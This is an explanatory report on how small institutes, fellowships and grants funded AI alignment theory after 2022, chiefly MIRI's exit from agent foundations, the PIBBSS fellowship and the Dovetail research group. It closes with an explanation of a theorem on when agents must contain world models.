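# Small Institutes, Fellowships and Conferences for AI Alignment Theory after 2022

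## What alignment theory is and who paid for it before and after 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. They train a model, test how it behaves and change the training. Theoretical alignment research relies more on mathematics and conceptual argument. Theorists try to work out what would have to be true for people to trust an AI system, including one far more capable than any they can test today.

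Agent foundations is the branch of alignment theory that seeks mathematical definitions and theorems about agents, goals, optimisation (steering the world towards some outcomes rather than others) and world models (an agent's internal picture of how its surroundings work). Dovetail, a small research group, explains the approach in *Our research agenda*. The group calls the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have not yet agreed on the basic concepts or on what would count as success, so finding the right definitions is a large part of the job. Dovetail is betting that a few general properties of an AI system, such as how strongly it optimises or whether it does so only within one domain, largely determine whether it is safe. It is also betting that researchers can define these properties better with mathematics than by studying current models, and that the results will apply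 to the systems companies actually build. Nobody can check in advance whether the results will apply, which makes the work hard for funders to judge.

One question of this kind is when an agent that achieves many goals must contain a model of its world. A thermostat needs only one reading to keep a room at 20 degrees. A courier who can reach any address in a city from any other, while roads close at random, seems to need something like a map. Theorists want to know where between these cases success might become impossible without a model, and under which assumptions. The answer matters for safety because, if every sufficiently general agent has a model of its world, inspectors could try to extract it and read off what the agent expects its actions to bring about. Otherwise, they may search for a model that isn't there.

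Experiments can't settle whether every possible agent, including those that nobody has built, must contain a model of the world. An experimenter can take apart a trained network and find a map inside, but that shows only that this network has one. A failed search shows even less, since the map may exist in a form that the experimenter's tools miss. Somebody also has to decide first what counts as containing a model, such as whether a courier who has memorised ten thousand routes has a map. A proof could settle the question, for instance by showing that anyone who watched the agent choose among enough goals could work out from its choices how the world behaves. Experiments would still be useful for checking whether real systems fit the theorem's assumptions.

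### MIRI and its payers

For most of the field's history, the main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recounts its history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Agent foundations became its focus in 2013. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into new research directions that involved much more engineering, so agent foundations had stopped being its main focus some years before MIRI gave it up.

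Among foundations, Open Philanthropy paid the most. It has worked closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing more than $4 billion since 2014. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite doubts about its research programme, and $3.75 million over three years in 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase to a very favourable review by a highly regarded outside machine-learning researcher. The review covered MIRI's "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but they found it more credible than before that MIRI's work could be extremely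 valuable, partly because it differed so much from other AI safety research. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries.

Two more grants followed before the three years were up. Good Ventures lists $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in 2019, for alignment research, workshops, internships and a summer fellows programme. A grant of $7,703,750 over another two years followed in April 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remainder of the 2019 one would provide $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021. The four grants total about $14.6 million, and from 2017 on each new one arrived while the last was still running. A MIRI researcher could therefore spend several years on one problem without writing a grant application, as long-horizon work (research that yields useful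 results only after several years) clearly requires.

At about the same time, MIRI received two smaller grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes mostly modest grants from pooled donations, gave it $100,000 in 2020, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic and non-profit research groups, gave it $300,000. The largest gift, which MIRI announced in May 2021, came from an anonymous individual who had long supported it. The gift was worth $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025, roughly $15.6 million in all, more than the four Open Philanthropy grants together. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds in which evaluators recommend how Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, should give his money.

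The FTX Future Fund, which opened in early 2022 with money from the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, seemed likely to become another large funder, but FTX went bankrupt that November, which ended the fund. Researchers were also starting to expect powerful AI sooner. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the range of human abilities, was nine years away.

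### How MIRI left the field

MIRI withdrew from alignment research over about four years. MIRI (2024) dates the start of the cutback to late 2020 and 2021. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its chief executive, wrote that the research push of 2017 had largely failed, and the institute spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while it supported agent foundations on a smaller scale. When it announced a new leadership team in October 2023, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was "no longer our top priority". Bourgon's January 2024 strategy update ranked policy and communications above research. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) repeated the ranking and reported that MIRI was hiring for communications and for a new team on technical AI governance, the study of how AI regulation could work in practice.

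The agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the others would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, no longer expected this type of work to produce significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders considered and rejected giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's charitable status with its own restricted funds.

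MIRI's leaders made the decision because they thought alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that only an international halt to frontier AI development was likely to help. A lack of money was not the reason. MIRI expected to hold $16 million at the end of 2024, enough for just over two years, and it had spent at least $5.4 million a year from 2019 to 2023.

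Some people close to MIRI disputed the inference. In a footnote to Bourgon's update, one staff member argued that MIRI's greater comparative advantage over the medium to long term was in research, and that it should keep a substantial research effort, directed towards work that could support regulation. A reader of the June newsletter made a sharper objection. A halt is useful because it gives people more time to solve the problem, so an institute that campaigns for one has reason to keep its theorists. This seems right as far as it goes. A MIRI staff member answered that the institute still sponsored some alignment work and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the closure but dropped it after talking with the team and concluding that the theorists would do better in an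 organisation that believed in their work and could raise its own money.

The researchers immediately had to look for income. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. His main programme, "tiling agents", asks when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the talks that ended with the team's closure, and later on grant applications and job-hunting. Grant totals do not include this lost research time. He opened an account on Patreon, a site for monthly donations, and said he would rather have many people pay him because they valued the work than regularly justify it to grant-makers. A few theorists found another employer. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that its sister project ALTER-US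 had hired Alex Appel and one other researcher for learning-theoretic AI safety, which applies the mathematics of learning to questions about agents.

MIRI has prospered since. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year, about as much as in its research years, but mentioned only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Its 2026 projection still had $2.3 million under "Research", but most of that was for governance work. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Moskovitz then gave it $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz, whose foundation funded most of Open Philanthropy's giving, was again funding MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt.

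### What "pulled back" means

The view that funding for alignment theory pulled back after 2022 combines several claims that are not equally well supported. The field indisputably lost its main employer. The claim that the main foundation moved its research money elsewhere is only partly supported. The best evidence for it is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas that did not include agent foundations.

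Open Philanthropy's list of research areas included theory. One area was the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a trained network to generalise in one way rather than another, and another was the estimation of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure. Both concern neural networks as engineers now train them. The areas closest to agent foundations were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy announced a high bar for these and advised applicants who had a choice to pick another area. It also explained that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and did not rank research by importance, and it expected to fund some proposals outside the list.

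Grant periods were also short, typically six months to two years for a discrete project. In the same document, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes many years, or even decades, to yield usable techniques, though it thought there might still be time for such research to matter. A long-lived institute could apply for general support, but a new one faced a higher bar than other applicants.

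Funders continued to pay for training. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records that in April 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 for a summer fellowship that brings academics from other sciences into AI safety, following an award in March 2023. It classed the grant as capacity building, its name for field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting researchers rather than paying for their research. Coefficient Giving's *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* is a standing offer of the same kind of funding.

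The records support a narrow version of the common complaint. Open Philanthropy kept paying for a programme that trains people in and around this area, but its 2025 call for research left out agent foundations. Neither the call nor the fellowship award gives a total for theory before or after 2022, so they don't show whether its spending on theory fell. Training and research are also less separate than the accounting suggests, because fellows do research while they are on a stipend.

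### The kinds of support that took over

A fellowship in this field is a paid, mentored research period, usually of 10 weeks to 4 months. Newcomers need part of that time to prepare for original work on a problem. Because researchers have yet to agree on the field's definitions, this preparation is likely to take many weeks, and a ten-week programme may end soon afterwards.

SFF grants reach people who already have a project. One of its two unusual instruments is the speculation grant, a quick advance that SFF pays before it finishes the full review. The speed can matter more than the amount to someone whose salary stops next month. The advance counts towards the final award and may turn out to be larger than the sum the reviewers recommend. In 2025 an approved advance also guaranteed the application a place in the review.

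A matching pledge is money that a funder pays only to the extent that other donors also give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) introduced these pledges, at rates such as $0.50, $1 or $3 for each outside dollar, and its formula favoured applicants who agreed to take their money this way. For MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, SFF had promised to match the first $1.6 million one to one. Donors gave about $1.8 million, about $1.29 million of it from Christmas Day onwards, and MIRI collected the whole pledge. MIRI could draw on a 25-year reputation and a bestselling book, whereas a theorist with a few dozen readers may be promised the same match and collect little of it.

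Many of these people have no charity of their own, and foundations often cannot pay them directly. They use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a person or group, often for a percentage. MIRI's leaders decided against this arrangement for their departing team. SFF lists the charity that receives each of its grants, and Ashgro is listed for several small research groups.

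Follow-on funding is money that lets a person continue after a fellowship or first grant ends. Successive grants to MIRI let the whole institute continue in the same way. An independent researcher has to apply for it separately, often to a different funder, which may take months to decide.

It therefore helps to know who paid for any group that now does this work, how much they paid and for how long, what the group produced, and what happened next. The length of a grant needs to be compared with the start-up time it has to cover, and its size with the number of people it supports. Output is the hardest to judge, because counting papers favours questions that researchers can finish within a grant, and agent foundations has few of those. What happened next is often the most informative, because if a theorist has to leave a problem just after mastering it, most of the money has gone on learning.

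## PIBBSS, a fellowship for academics from other sciences

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits PhD students, postdocs and professors from other sciences and pays them to work on AI safety for a few months. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded the organisation in 2021, and it held its first fellowship in the summer of 2022 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name. Ammann directed the organisation until spring 2024, then stayed on as president of its board while working for ARIA, a British government research agency.

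The founders started from the observation that many sciences already study intelligent behaviour, in brains, animal colonies, economies and legal systems, but that little of this knowledge reaches AI alignment researchers. For its first summer, PIBBSS offered researchers from these fields 10 to 12 weeks on a project that joined their own subject to AI safety, with an experienced alignment researcher as mentor. In 2023, Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, looked for abilities that a group of language models might have and a single, more powerful model might lack. The same year, Ninell Oldenburg built simulated agents that work out a community's rules by watching who obeys them and who breaks them.

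PIBBSS justifies this with a comparison to engineering. People first built bridges by trial and error, and many fell down. A modern engineer can state that a given bridge has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing under loads below three tonnes. PIBBSS wants researchers to be able to make similar statements about AI systems, and believes this will take a mature science of AI that draws on several existing sciences.

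An ant colony and a language model may have too little in common for ideas about one to help explain the other. In a review of its first summer, which had 20 fellows and 14 mentors, PIBBSS reported that projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds made valuable progress most consistently, and that about half of them built up research momentum. The questions in these projects resemble ones that decision theorists, information theorists and cognitive scientists already study, so the fellows could use their existing vocabulary. Fellows who tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to trained neural networks had to invent a vocabulary first, and those who succeeded mostly knew some machine learning beforehand. The organisers added that the more theoretical work mostly benefits AI safety indirectly, through better foresight about how AI systems will behave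 and through later work on specifying goals or interpreting models.

### Length and pay

PrincInt is now involved in four kinds of research post. At the start of 2026, it advertised a summer fellowship in London and postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. Later that year, PIBBSS announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town. The affiliateship, a longer placement for researchers who can already work independently, began in January 2024. PIBBSS raised money for it on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund.

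| Post | Length | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Summer fellowship, London, June to September 2026 | 3 months | $4,000 a month and housing support |
| Winter fellowship, Cape Town, November 2026 to February 2027 | about 3 months | $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight |
| Affiliateship | 6 months | costs PIBBSS about $50,000 per researcher |
| Fields Institute postdoc | 2 years | CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year |

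Only the postdoc approaches the length of an ordinary academic post. According to an undated copy of PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page on an unofficial site, affiliate placements last 6 to 12 months and PrincInt is not actively enrolling new affiliates. If that is still true, the only next step within PrincInt for a fellow who finishes in September is a mathematics postdoc. PrincInt also runs a six-week applied mathematics programme with Iliad, an organisation that began with a yearly conference.

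PIBBSS moved some of the newcomers' preparation to before the fellowship. The 2022 fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, and the 2023 cohort also had preparatory reading groups. This probably saves several weeks of paid time, but the reading groups only cover the field in general, so fellows still have to learn about their particular problem during the summer.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger mentored programme for alignment researchers, recommended PIBBSS to donors on Manifund. He thinks researchers he calls Connectors, who bridge exploratory theory and experiment and sometimes start new lines of research, need 12 to 24 months to develop. He considers MATS, which lasts 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension, far from ideal for them. He saw substantial value in having PIBBSS to support their development and take riskier bets than MATS does. But he estimated that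 a PIBBSS fellow gets at most a quarter of the time needed, and a six-month affiliate at most half.

### Who pays

PIBBSS has grown from modest grants. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, found in a quick search that it had received $240,000 from Open Philanthropy and $186,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023. For the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Foresight Institute and a funder of research on cooperative AI. The organisers still had to cut the closing retreat for lack of money, and later decided they had underestimated its value. They told prospective 2025 applicants that they would officially open the programme once they had confirmed its funding.

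In its Manifund appeal, PIBBSS estimated that $3 million would cover 18 months of operations, with about seven full-time technical staff and a fellowship of 20 places. The smallest budget, $1.2 million, would support four technical staff and 10 fellows for 12 months, and the largest, $5.1 million, would last 24 months. PIBBSS put the cost of one extra fellow at about $30,000 for three months, two and a half times the $12,000 stipend that a London fellow received in 2026. Housing, travel, office space and research support presumably account for much of the difference. By these figures an affiliate, who stays longer, costs less per month than a fellow, about $8,300 against $10,000. PIBBSS nevertheless told donors in January 2025 that it would use small unrestricted gifts to add fellows before affiliates.

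Kidd gave $25,000, the minimum for the project to go ahead on Manifund. He said his donation would not matter much given the size of PIBBSS's budget, but he wanted to give other donors time to consider the project. He also said that the usual large funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), so PIBBSS would benefit from a wider range of donors.

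The largest award, Open Philanthropy's $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship, came in April 2025. It was about seven times the 2023 figure that Chen found. Good Ventures records it as three grants from the capacity-building budget. It would pay for about 56 places at PIBBSS's own price for an extra fellow, more than two full cohorts, although fixed costs would reduce that number. It funds a fellowship for academics, so it doesn't directly address what fellows live on afterwards.

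The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a further $1,014,000 for PIBBSS in its 2025 round. PIBBSS had already been awarded $20,000 of this as a speculation grant. The other $994,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge, open until 30 June 2026, so the amount paid depended on how much PIBBSS raised. There seems to be no public record of how much of the match it collected.

Support within the Survival and Flourishing Fund was also narrow. Three evaluators on its Freedom Track, including Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, accounted for $1,002,000 of the recommendation, while the six on the Main Track recommended $12,000. The fund designed its process to favour applications that at least one evaluator is excited about, which suits an unusual programme like PIBBSS. It also makes the programme's funding vulnerable, because another panel might value it about as little as the Main Track did. The fund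 planned to announce its 2026 recommendations during the autumn, with an estimated $20 million to $40 million in total for all applicants. By then PrincInt had recruited for Cape Town.

Leech's impression was that PIBBSS usually has less than a year's funding in hand, even though its strategy is to make long-term bets, most of which will fail. MIRI's overlapping grants had let its researchers plan years ahead. PIBBSS can promise a fellow one summer with some confidence, but promising several years from the same funds would be a considerable risk.

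### Where the alumni went

PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni, including people who went on to Anthropic, Google, the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard. Others returned to academic work or started their own organisations. Adam Shai, an affiliate with a PhD from Caltech and research experience in neuroscience at Stanford, founded the research group Simplex. PIBBSS selected these examples and hasn't published a breakdown of how many people went where.

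Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law at Touro University, was a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. He wrote a paper proposing that courts hold AI developers strictly liable for harm, with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure, and later joined PIBBSS's board. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, spent the 2024 fellowship on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models generalise from data. He planned to keep working with researchers in the area and hoped to direct his own students towards it. Agustín Martínez Suñé, another 2024 fellow, received a postdoctoral offer that PIBBSS credits directly to the fellowship, and began setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

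Weil and Liokumovich already had university posts, so their universities could keep paying them after the stipend ended. This may be the best argument for recruiting established academics into theory. A professor who becomes interested in alignment over a summer can work on it for ten years without applying to an AI safety funder, and can involve students. However, after 2022 the organisers suspected that obligations at home reduced the time some fellows gave to the programme and influenced their choice of topic.

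Outsiders have collected little evidence specific to PIBBSS. Chris Clay, in *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, collected over 600 alumni profiles from nine programmes, 31 of them from PIBBSS. Three of the 31 (9.7%) had done another fellowship afterwards, against an average of 11.1% across all nine programmes. PIBBSS alumni do not seem to move repeatedly from one fellowship to the next, though Clay could only count people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn. He also estimated that about 80% of alumni across all nine programmes still worked in AI safety, but he did so quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety work.

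Even an exact figure would not show how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes including PIBBSS and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. She proposed a fairly cheap remedy. Programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so they could compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it, who should be much alike. If many more of the admitted applicants work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme probably made the difference. PIBBSS takes about 20 people at a time, too few for a reliable result, so it would have to pool its data with other programmes.

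Thomas-Walters also questioned whether somebody equally good would have filled the job that an alumnus got. This matters less for PIBBSS than for most programmes, because a law professor who starts writing about AI liability has not taken a vacancy from anyone. In 2022 the organisers' own estimate was that the fellowship had made a real difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk, though it was too early to tell how many would stay.

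### What the fellows produced

Evidence about research is harder to find than evidence about careers. The organisers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on promising research, but they also listed a shortage of results that could be communicated to others as a main failing. When a reader asked why their review did not link to the research, the organisers answered that much of it was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to journals or conferences, some wanted to develop their projects further first, and some had worked mainly to inform their mentor's thinking. The organisers also cited the risk of publishing hazardous information, and offered to discuss a more detailed assessment privately with evaluators.

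The answer is reasonable, since good theoretical work often takes longer than a summer to write up. But a reader in 2023 had to rely on the organisers' account of the results. Sandbrink and colleagues' paper on how far reinforcement learning can model learning across development began in the 2022 fellowship and appeared at a cognitive science conference two years later, too late for a funder deciding on renewal after twelve months.

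In response, the organisers asked each of the 18 fellows of 2023 for three written reports, at the start, middle and end, and had them present their work at a closing symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. The fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average than those of 2022. Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who described these changes, were considerably more excited about the results. They also published a list of the projects. Nearly all the entries describe written work or experiments, although one fellow submitted nothing in writing.

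Martín Soto's project, on updateless decision theory, was the closest to MIRI's old programme. An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned certain facts, even when the facts make another action look better. Soto searched for an algorithm that would do this for logical facts, such as the results of long calculations, and satisfy several informally stated requirements. He found one that met many of these requirements but not some important ones, and worked out which requirements conflict with each other. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in AI alignment. Another mentor reported learning a theorem from a fellow about when an agent that can revise its own decision procedure would choose to keep it.

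The 2024 cohort was smaller, with 12 people, one of them a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. Magdalena Wache wrote a full mathematical treatment of factored space models, which describe cause and effect between different levels of abstraction. Matthew Clarke examined sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, and found that some features occur together much more often than they would if they were independent. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at 7 out of 10 or higher. Mentors know the work well, but they also helped choose and shape it, so their ratings are weaker evidence than an outside review would be. The fellows and mentors wanted more support after the fellowship, and the organisers agreed to strengthen it.

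PIBBSS cited five papers in its appeal to donors on Manifund: Weil's on liability, Sandbrink's, Oldenburg's on learning social norms, Dombrowski and Corlouer's on lying in language models, and one by Shai and colleagues on the geometry of language models' beliefs about a hidden process. Three had been accepted at a conference or workshop, and Shai's was still under review. The list is respectable for a three-year-old organisation, but none of the papers belongs to agent foundations in the narrow sense. The two on language models came from the affiliateship rather than the fellowship. That fits the idea that longer placements produce more, though affiliates are also selected for their ability to work independently.

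### Does it serve theory?

Critics often complain that fellowships in this field mainly supply staff to AI companies. PIBBSS invites this criticism by advertising alumni at Anthropic and Google, and nobody can check how far it is true without a published breakdown of where alumni work. However, in Clay's rough figures for all nine programmes, most alumni who still worked in AI safety were at non-profits.

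Kidd worried that PIBBSS seemed to be turning away from risky basic research towards mainstream interpretability, which might attract more funding. He wrote that this would be a mistake because the field needs somewhere for "weird ideas". The projects partly support his view. About five of the 20 fellows in 2022 worked on agent foundations. In 2023 at least four of 18 studied the nature of agents, including Soto and Cecilia Wood, who asked what happens to an agent that can modify its own goals. In 2024 the clearest example of such work was Mateusz Bagiński's conceptual study of what drives goal-achieving thought, and Wache's work was similar. These numbers are small, and they may reflect who applied as much as what the organisers wanted.

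The organisers come closest to replying in the Manifund appeal itself, where they explain how their taste in research differs from that of others. They agree with MIRI and similar groups that safety guarantees will need new concepts, but disagree with them about experiments, which they think can lead to new concepts if researchers design them so that the results carry over to other kinds of model. They also think mainstream interpretability researchers do too little to rule out that an apparent finding is a coincidence. They expect companies to do much of the work on training methods that make current models behave better anyway. On this account, a fellow who studies a language model is still doing theory, provided the aim is a general result.

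I find this persuasive for work like Shai's, where a mathematical theory predicted what an experimenter should find inside a network.

 It fits less well with a question like Soto's, which no experiment on a present-day model would settle.

After the 2024 fellowship, the organisers counted closer engagement with present-day systems among the year's gains, but promised a better balance of technical and theoretical directions for 2025. Their longest commitment since then has been to two-year salaried posts for mathematical work at the Fields Institute. The advertised subjects include mean-field theories of deep learning, which describe very large networks by their average behaviour, and the geometry of the landscapes that networks move through as they learn. All of the subjects concern trained neural networks, and none is in agent foundations.

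## Dovetail, an agent foundations group run on small grants

Dovetail works only on agent foundations, which PrincInt's two-year posts in Toronto do not cover. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, leads the group with Alfred Harwood. The group hopes, among other things, to restate mathematically the arguments that AI could destroy humanity. It thinks the current arguments are conceptual, give developers little guidance except to stop, and have failed to persuade many machine-learning engineers.

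Altair had worked at several companies but never in academia. He first led other researchers at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join projects proposed by more experienced people. His project addressed the "agent structure problem", which asks roughly whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one. Harwood attended the camp in January 2024, after a physics PhD on feedback loops in quantum mechanics, according to Dovetail's *Contributors*.

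### The first cohort

In September 2024 Altair advertised for people to join him, using a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He offered $25 an hour, which he thought was about what a graduate student earns, for 20 hours a week over three months, with a decent chance of an extension. Fourteen people applied, and he interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow had already been working with him since the camp. He turned some applicants down because they knew too little mathematics, and others because they knew so much that he could not have helped them. He was impressed by the applicants and wished he had more money to give out.

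By mid-February 2025, Altair had paid the four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of research. That is $6,000 each, compared with the $30,000 that PIBBSS estimated for one extra fellow over three months. The comparison favors Dovetail because its fellows worked part-time from home, and the $6,000 excludes pay for Altair himself and for contractors who provided other services. The fund allowed Altair to keep the whole grant as salary, but he expected to have spent about $60,000 by the end of the extension, which would leave him little or nothing. Before the grant arrived, he had paid one of the fellows with his own money.

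The fellows wrote eight posts for LessWrong, the discussion site where much alignment theory first appears. Four explained existing results, two contained small original results, and two set out ideas that the fellows had not yet put into mathematical form. Altair also built a website and a wiki about the group's research problems. He extended the fellowship by three or four months because he thought the same people would be much more likely to get results in a second period.

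Fellows spent most of the first period learning the field, as participants had at the camp. In his 2024 advertisement, Altair estimated that this would take about six weeks. After the first cohort, he wrote that it still took about three months to bring people in. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement again gave about six weeks, but for learning enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. These figures may be consistent, because understanding a question takes less time than becoming able to help answer it, and the first fellows worked part-time. A thousand hours among four people is 250 hours each, or just over six weeks of full-time work. Nobody timed the fellows, but Altair had much the same experience with two different groups.

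He let each of the four fellows choose a project, so they worked on separate subjects, collaborated little, and went beyond what he could follow. He later thought some of them would have been just as happy working on a shared problem.

### Why there were no papers

Altair said the fellows lacked papers because they had no results to put in them. He thought someone could have turned the existing material into papers, but that these would mostly have wasted readers' time. Projects of similar length at PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp do lead to papers, and he believed that most of those centre on an experiment. A fellow can train a small model, test a hypothesis and analyse the data within three months, and often has a coherent paper even if the result was unexpected. Other short projects succeed because of who leads them, such as a professor with a laboratory and enough earlier research to break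 off a small piece. He thought that useful progress in agent foundations that can be communicated to others takes longer than three months.

He also blamed himself, since he could think of researchers who had produced comparable theory in that time. He had encouraged the fellows to write explainers, which takes time away from new work, because he thought good explanations were scarce and writing one shows newcomers what they don't yet understand. He thought the community around LessWrong was mostly wrong to publish so little in academic venues, and he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would produce more results.

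Altair was unusually frank about his ability, acknowledging that after three years of research he had not produced a result and that he could not keep up with four technical projects even when he had set them. In his favor, a funder had backed him, several people had chosen to spend months in his groups, and their anonymous feedback was almost entirely positive. He discounted some of this because he had seen others repeatedly win the same approval while, in his opinion, using the money poorly. None of it shows that he is a poor leader, but Dovetail had no important theorem by early 2025, so anyone deciding then whether to give it more money had to rely on eight posts and the opinions of the people involved.

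### A government grant and a year's pay

Altair wanted enough money to hire people full-time for at least a year. He got nearly that much from ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which was funding small mathematical projects on AI safety outside its main programme, with up to £500,000 each for up to two years. In its call for proposals, *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), ARIA said it cared more about applicants' ideas and motivation than their CVs, and wanted projects that other funders neglect. These terms suited a group without university posts or published papers.

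ARIA lists Dovetail, under Harwood's name, among 15 projects funded through *Mathematics for Safe AI*, all active in mid-2026. Neither side seems to have published the grant's size or end date, but the posts Dovetail advertised allow a rough guess at the size. It planned a group of about four to six people at £36,000 a year, which would come to between £144,000 and £216,000 if all of them worked full-time for a full year, before any pay for Altair and Harwood. If the grant began in summer 2025, ARIA's two-year limit means it would end by summer 2027. There is no sign yet of a successor grant, though ARIA now takes applications for such projects on a rolling basis.

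The new fellowship lasted 10 weeks, with an extension to one year for some fellows. Dovetail called the 10 weeks an extended work trial. Applicants could range from keen undergraduates to postdocs, and those who passed the interviews received £200 to write a project proposal. The group doubted that anyone would get results in 10 weeks, but asked each fellow for a write-up at the end. It expected those who stayed for the year to produce something about once a quarter.

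At least seven people joined the cohort that began around November 2025, more than the planned four to six. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion*, they presented their projects one at a time from the end of January, partly because they were finishing on different dates. The title of one talk, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", sounds close to Altair's question at the camp. Another talk introduced computational mechanics, a theory of how much a system must remember to predict a process. One fellow was reviewing what people in different fields mean by "world model".

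Dovetail recruited again in spring 2026. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised the posts to its students and staff in April, asking for strong mathematical ability, with or without experience of AI safety. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, a listing on an effective altruism website, gives the same pay and 10-week length, with a start by 1 June. Applicants now had to live in the UK, probably because ARIA normally requires most of a project's costs and staff time to be there. The listing doesn't include the option of a further year, but it is a short machine-written summary, so the option may still exist.

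### When an agent must have a model of its world

The group's most substantial result so far concerns the question about thermostats and couriers from the start of this reference, which is when an agent must contain a model of its surroundings. In his September 2024 project list, Altair suggested modifying a theorem from control theory to show that a controller which does its job approximately must have an approximate model of its environment. Nine months later, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a theorem of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract the model from the agent's choices alone.

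They assume an environment with finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks one of at least two actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other. An agent here is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or perform a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals combine several of these, in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might aim either to repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or to find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

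The agent is allowed a failure rate δ, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.2, it must succeed at least 40% of the time where the best possible agent succeeds half the time. A world model here is a table of the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each next state.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that a robot in a corridor can push a sticking door, which opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. An observer who does not know the 30% gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

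- step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most r times;
- step right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than r times.

A competent robot steps towards the likelier alternative. When r is 2, stepping left succeeds 38% of the time and stepping right 62%, so it steps right. When r is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it steps left. The observer can infer from this switch that the median number of openings in ten pushes is three, which puts the door's probability of opening between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, the range would be only about 0.01 wide. The observer can fill in the whole table by repeating the procedure for other actions and states, watching only the robot's first steps.

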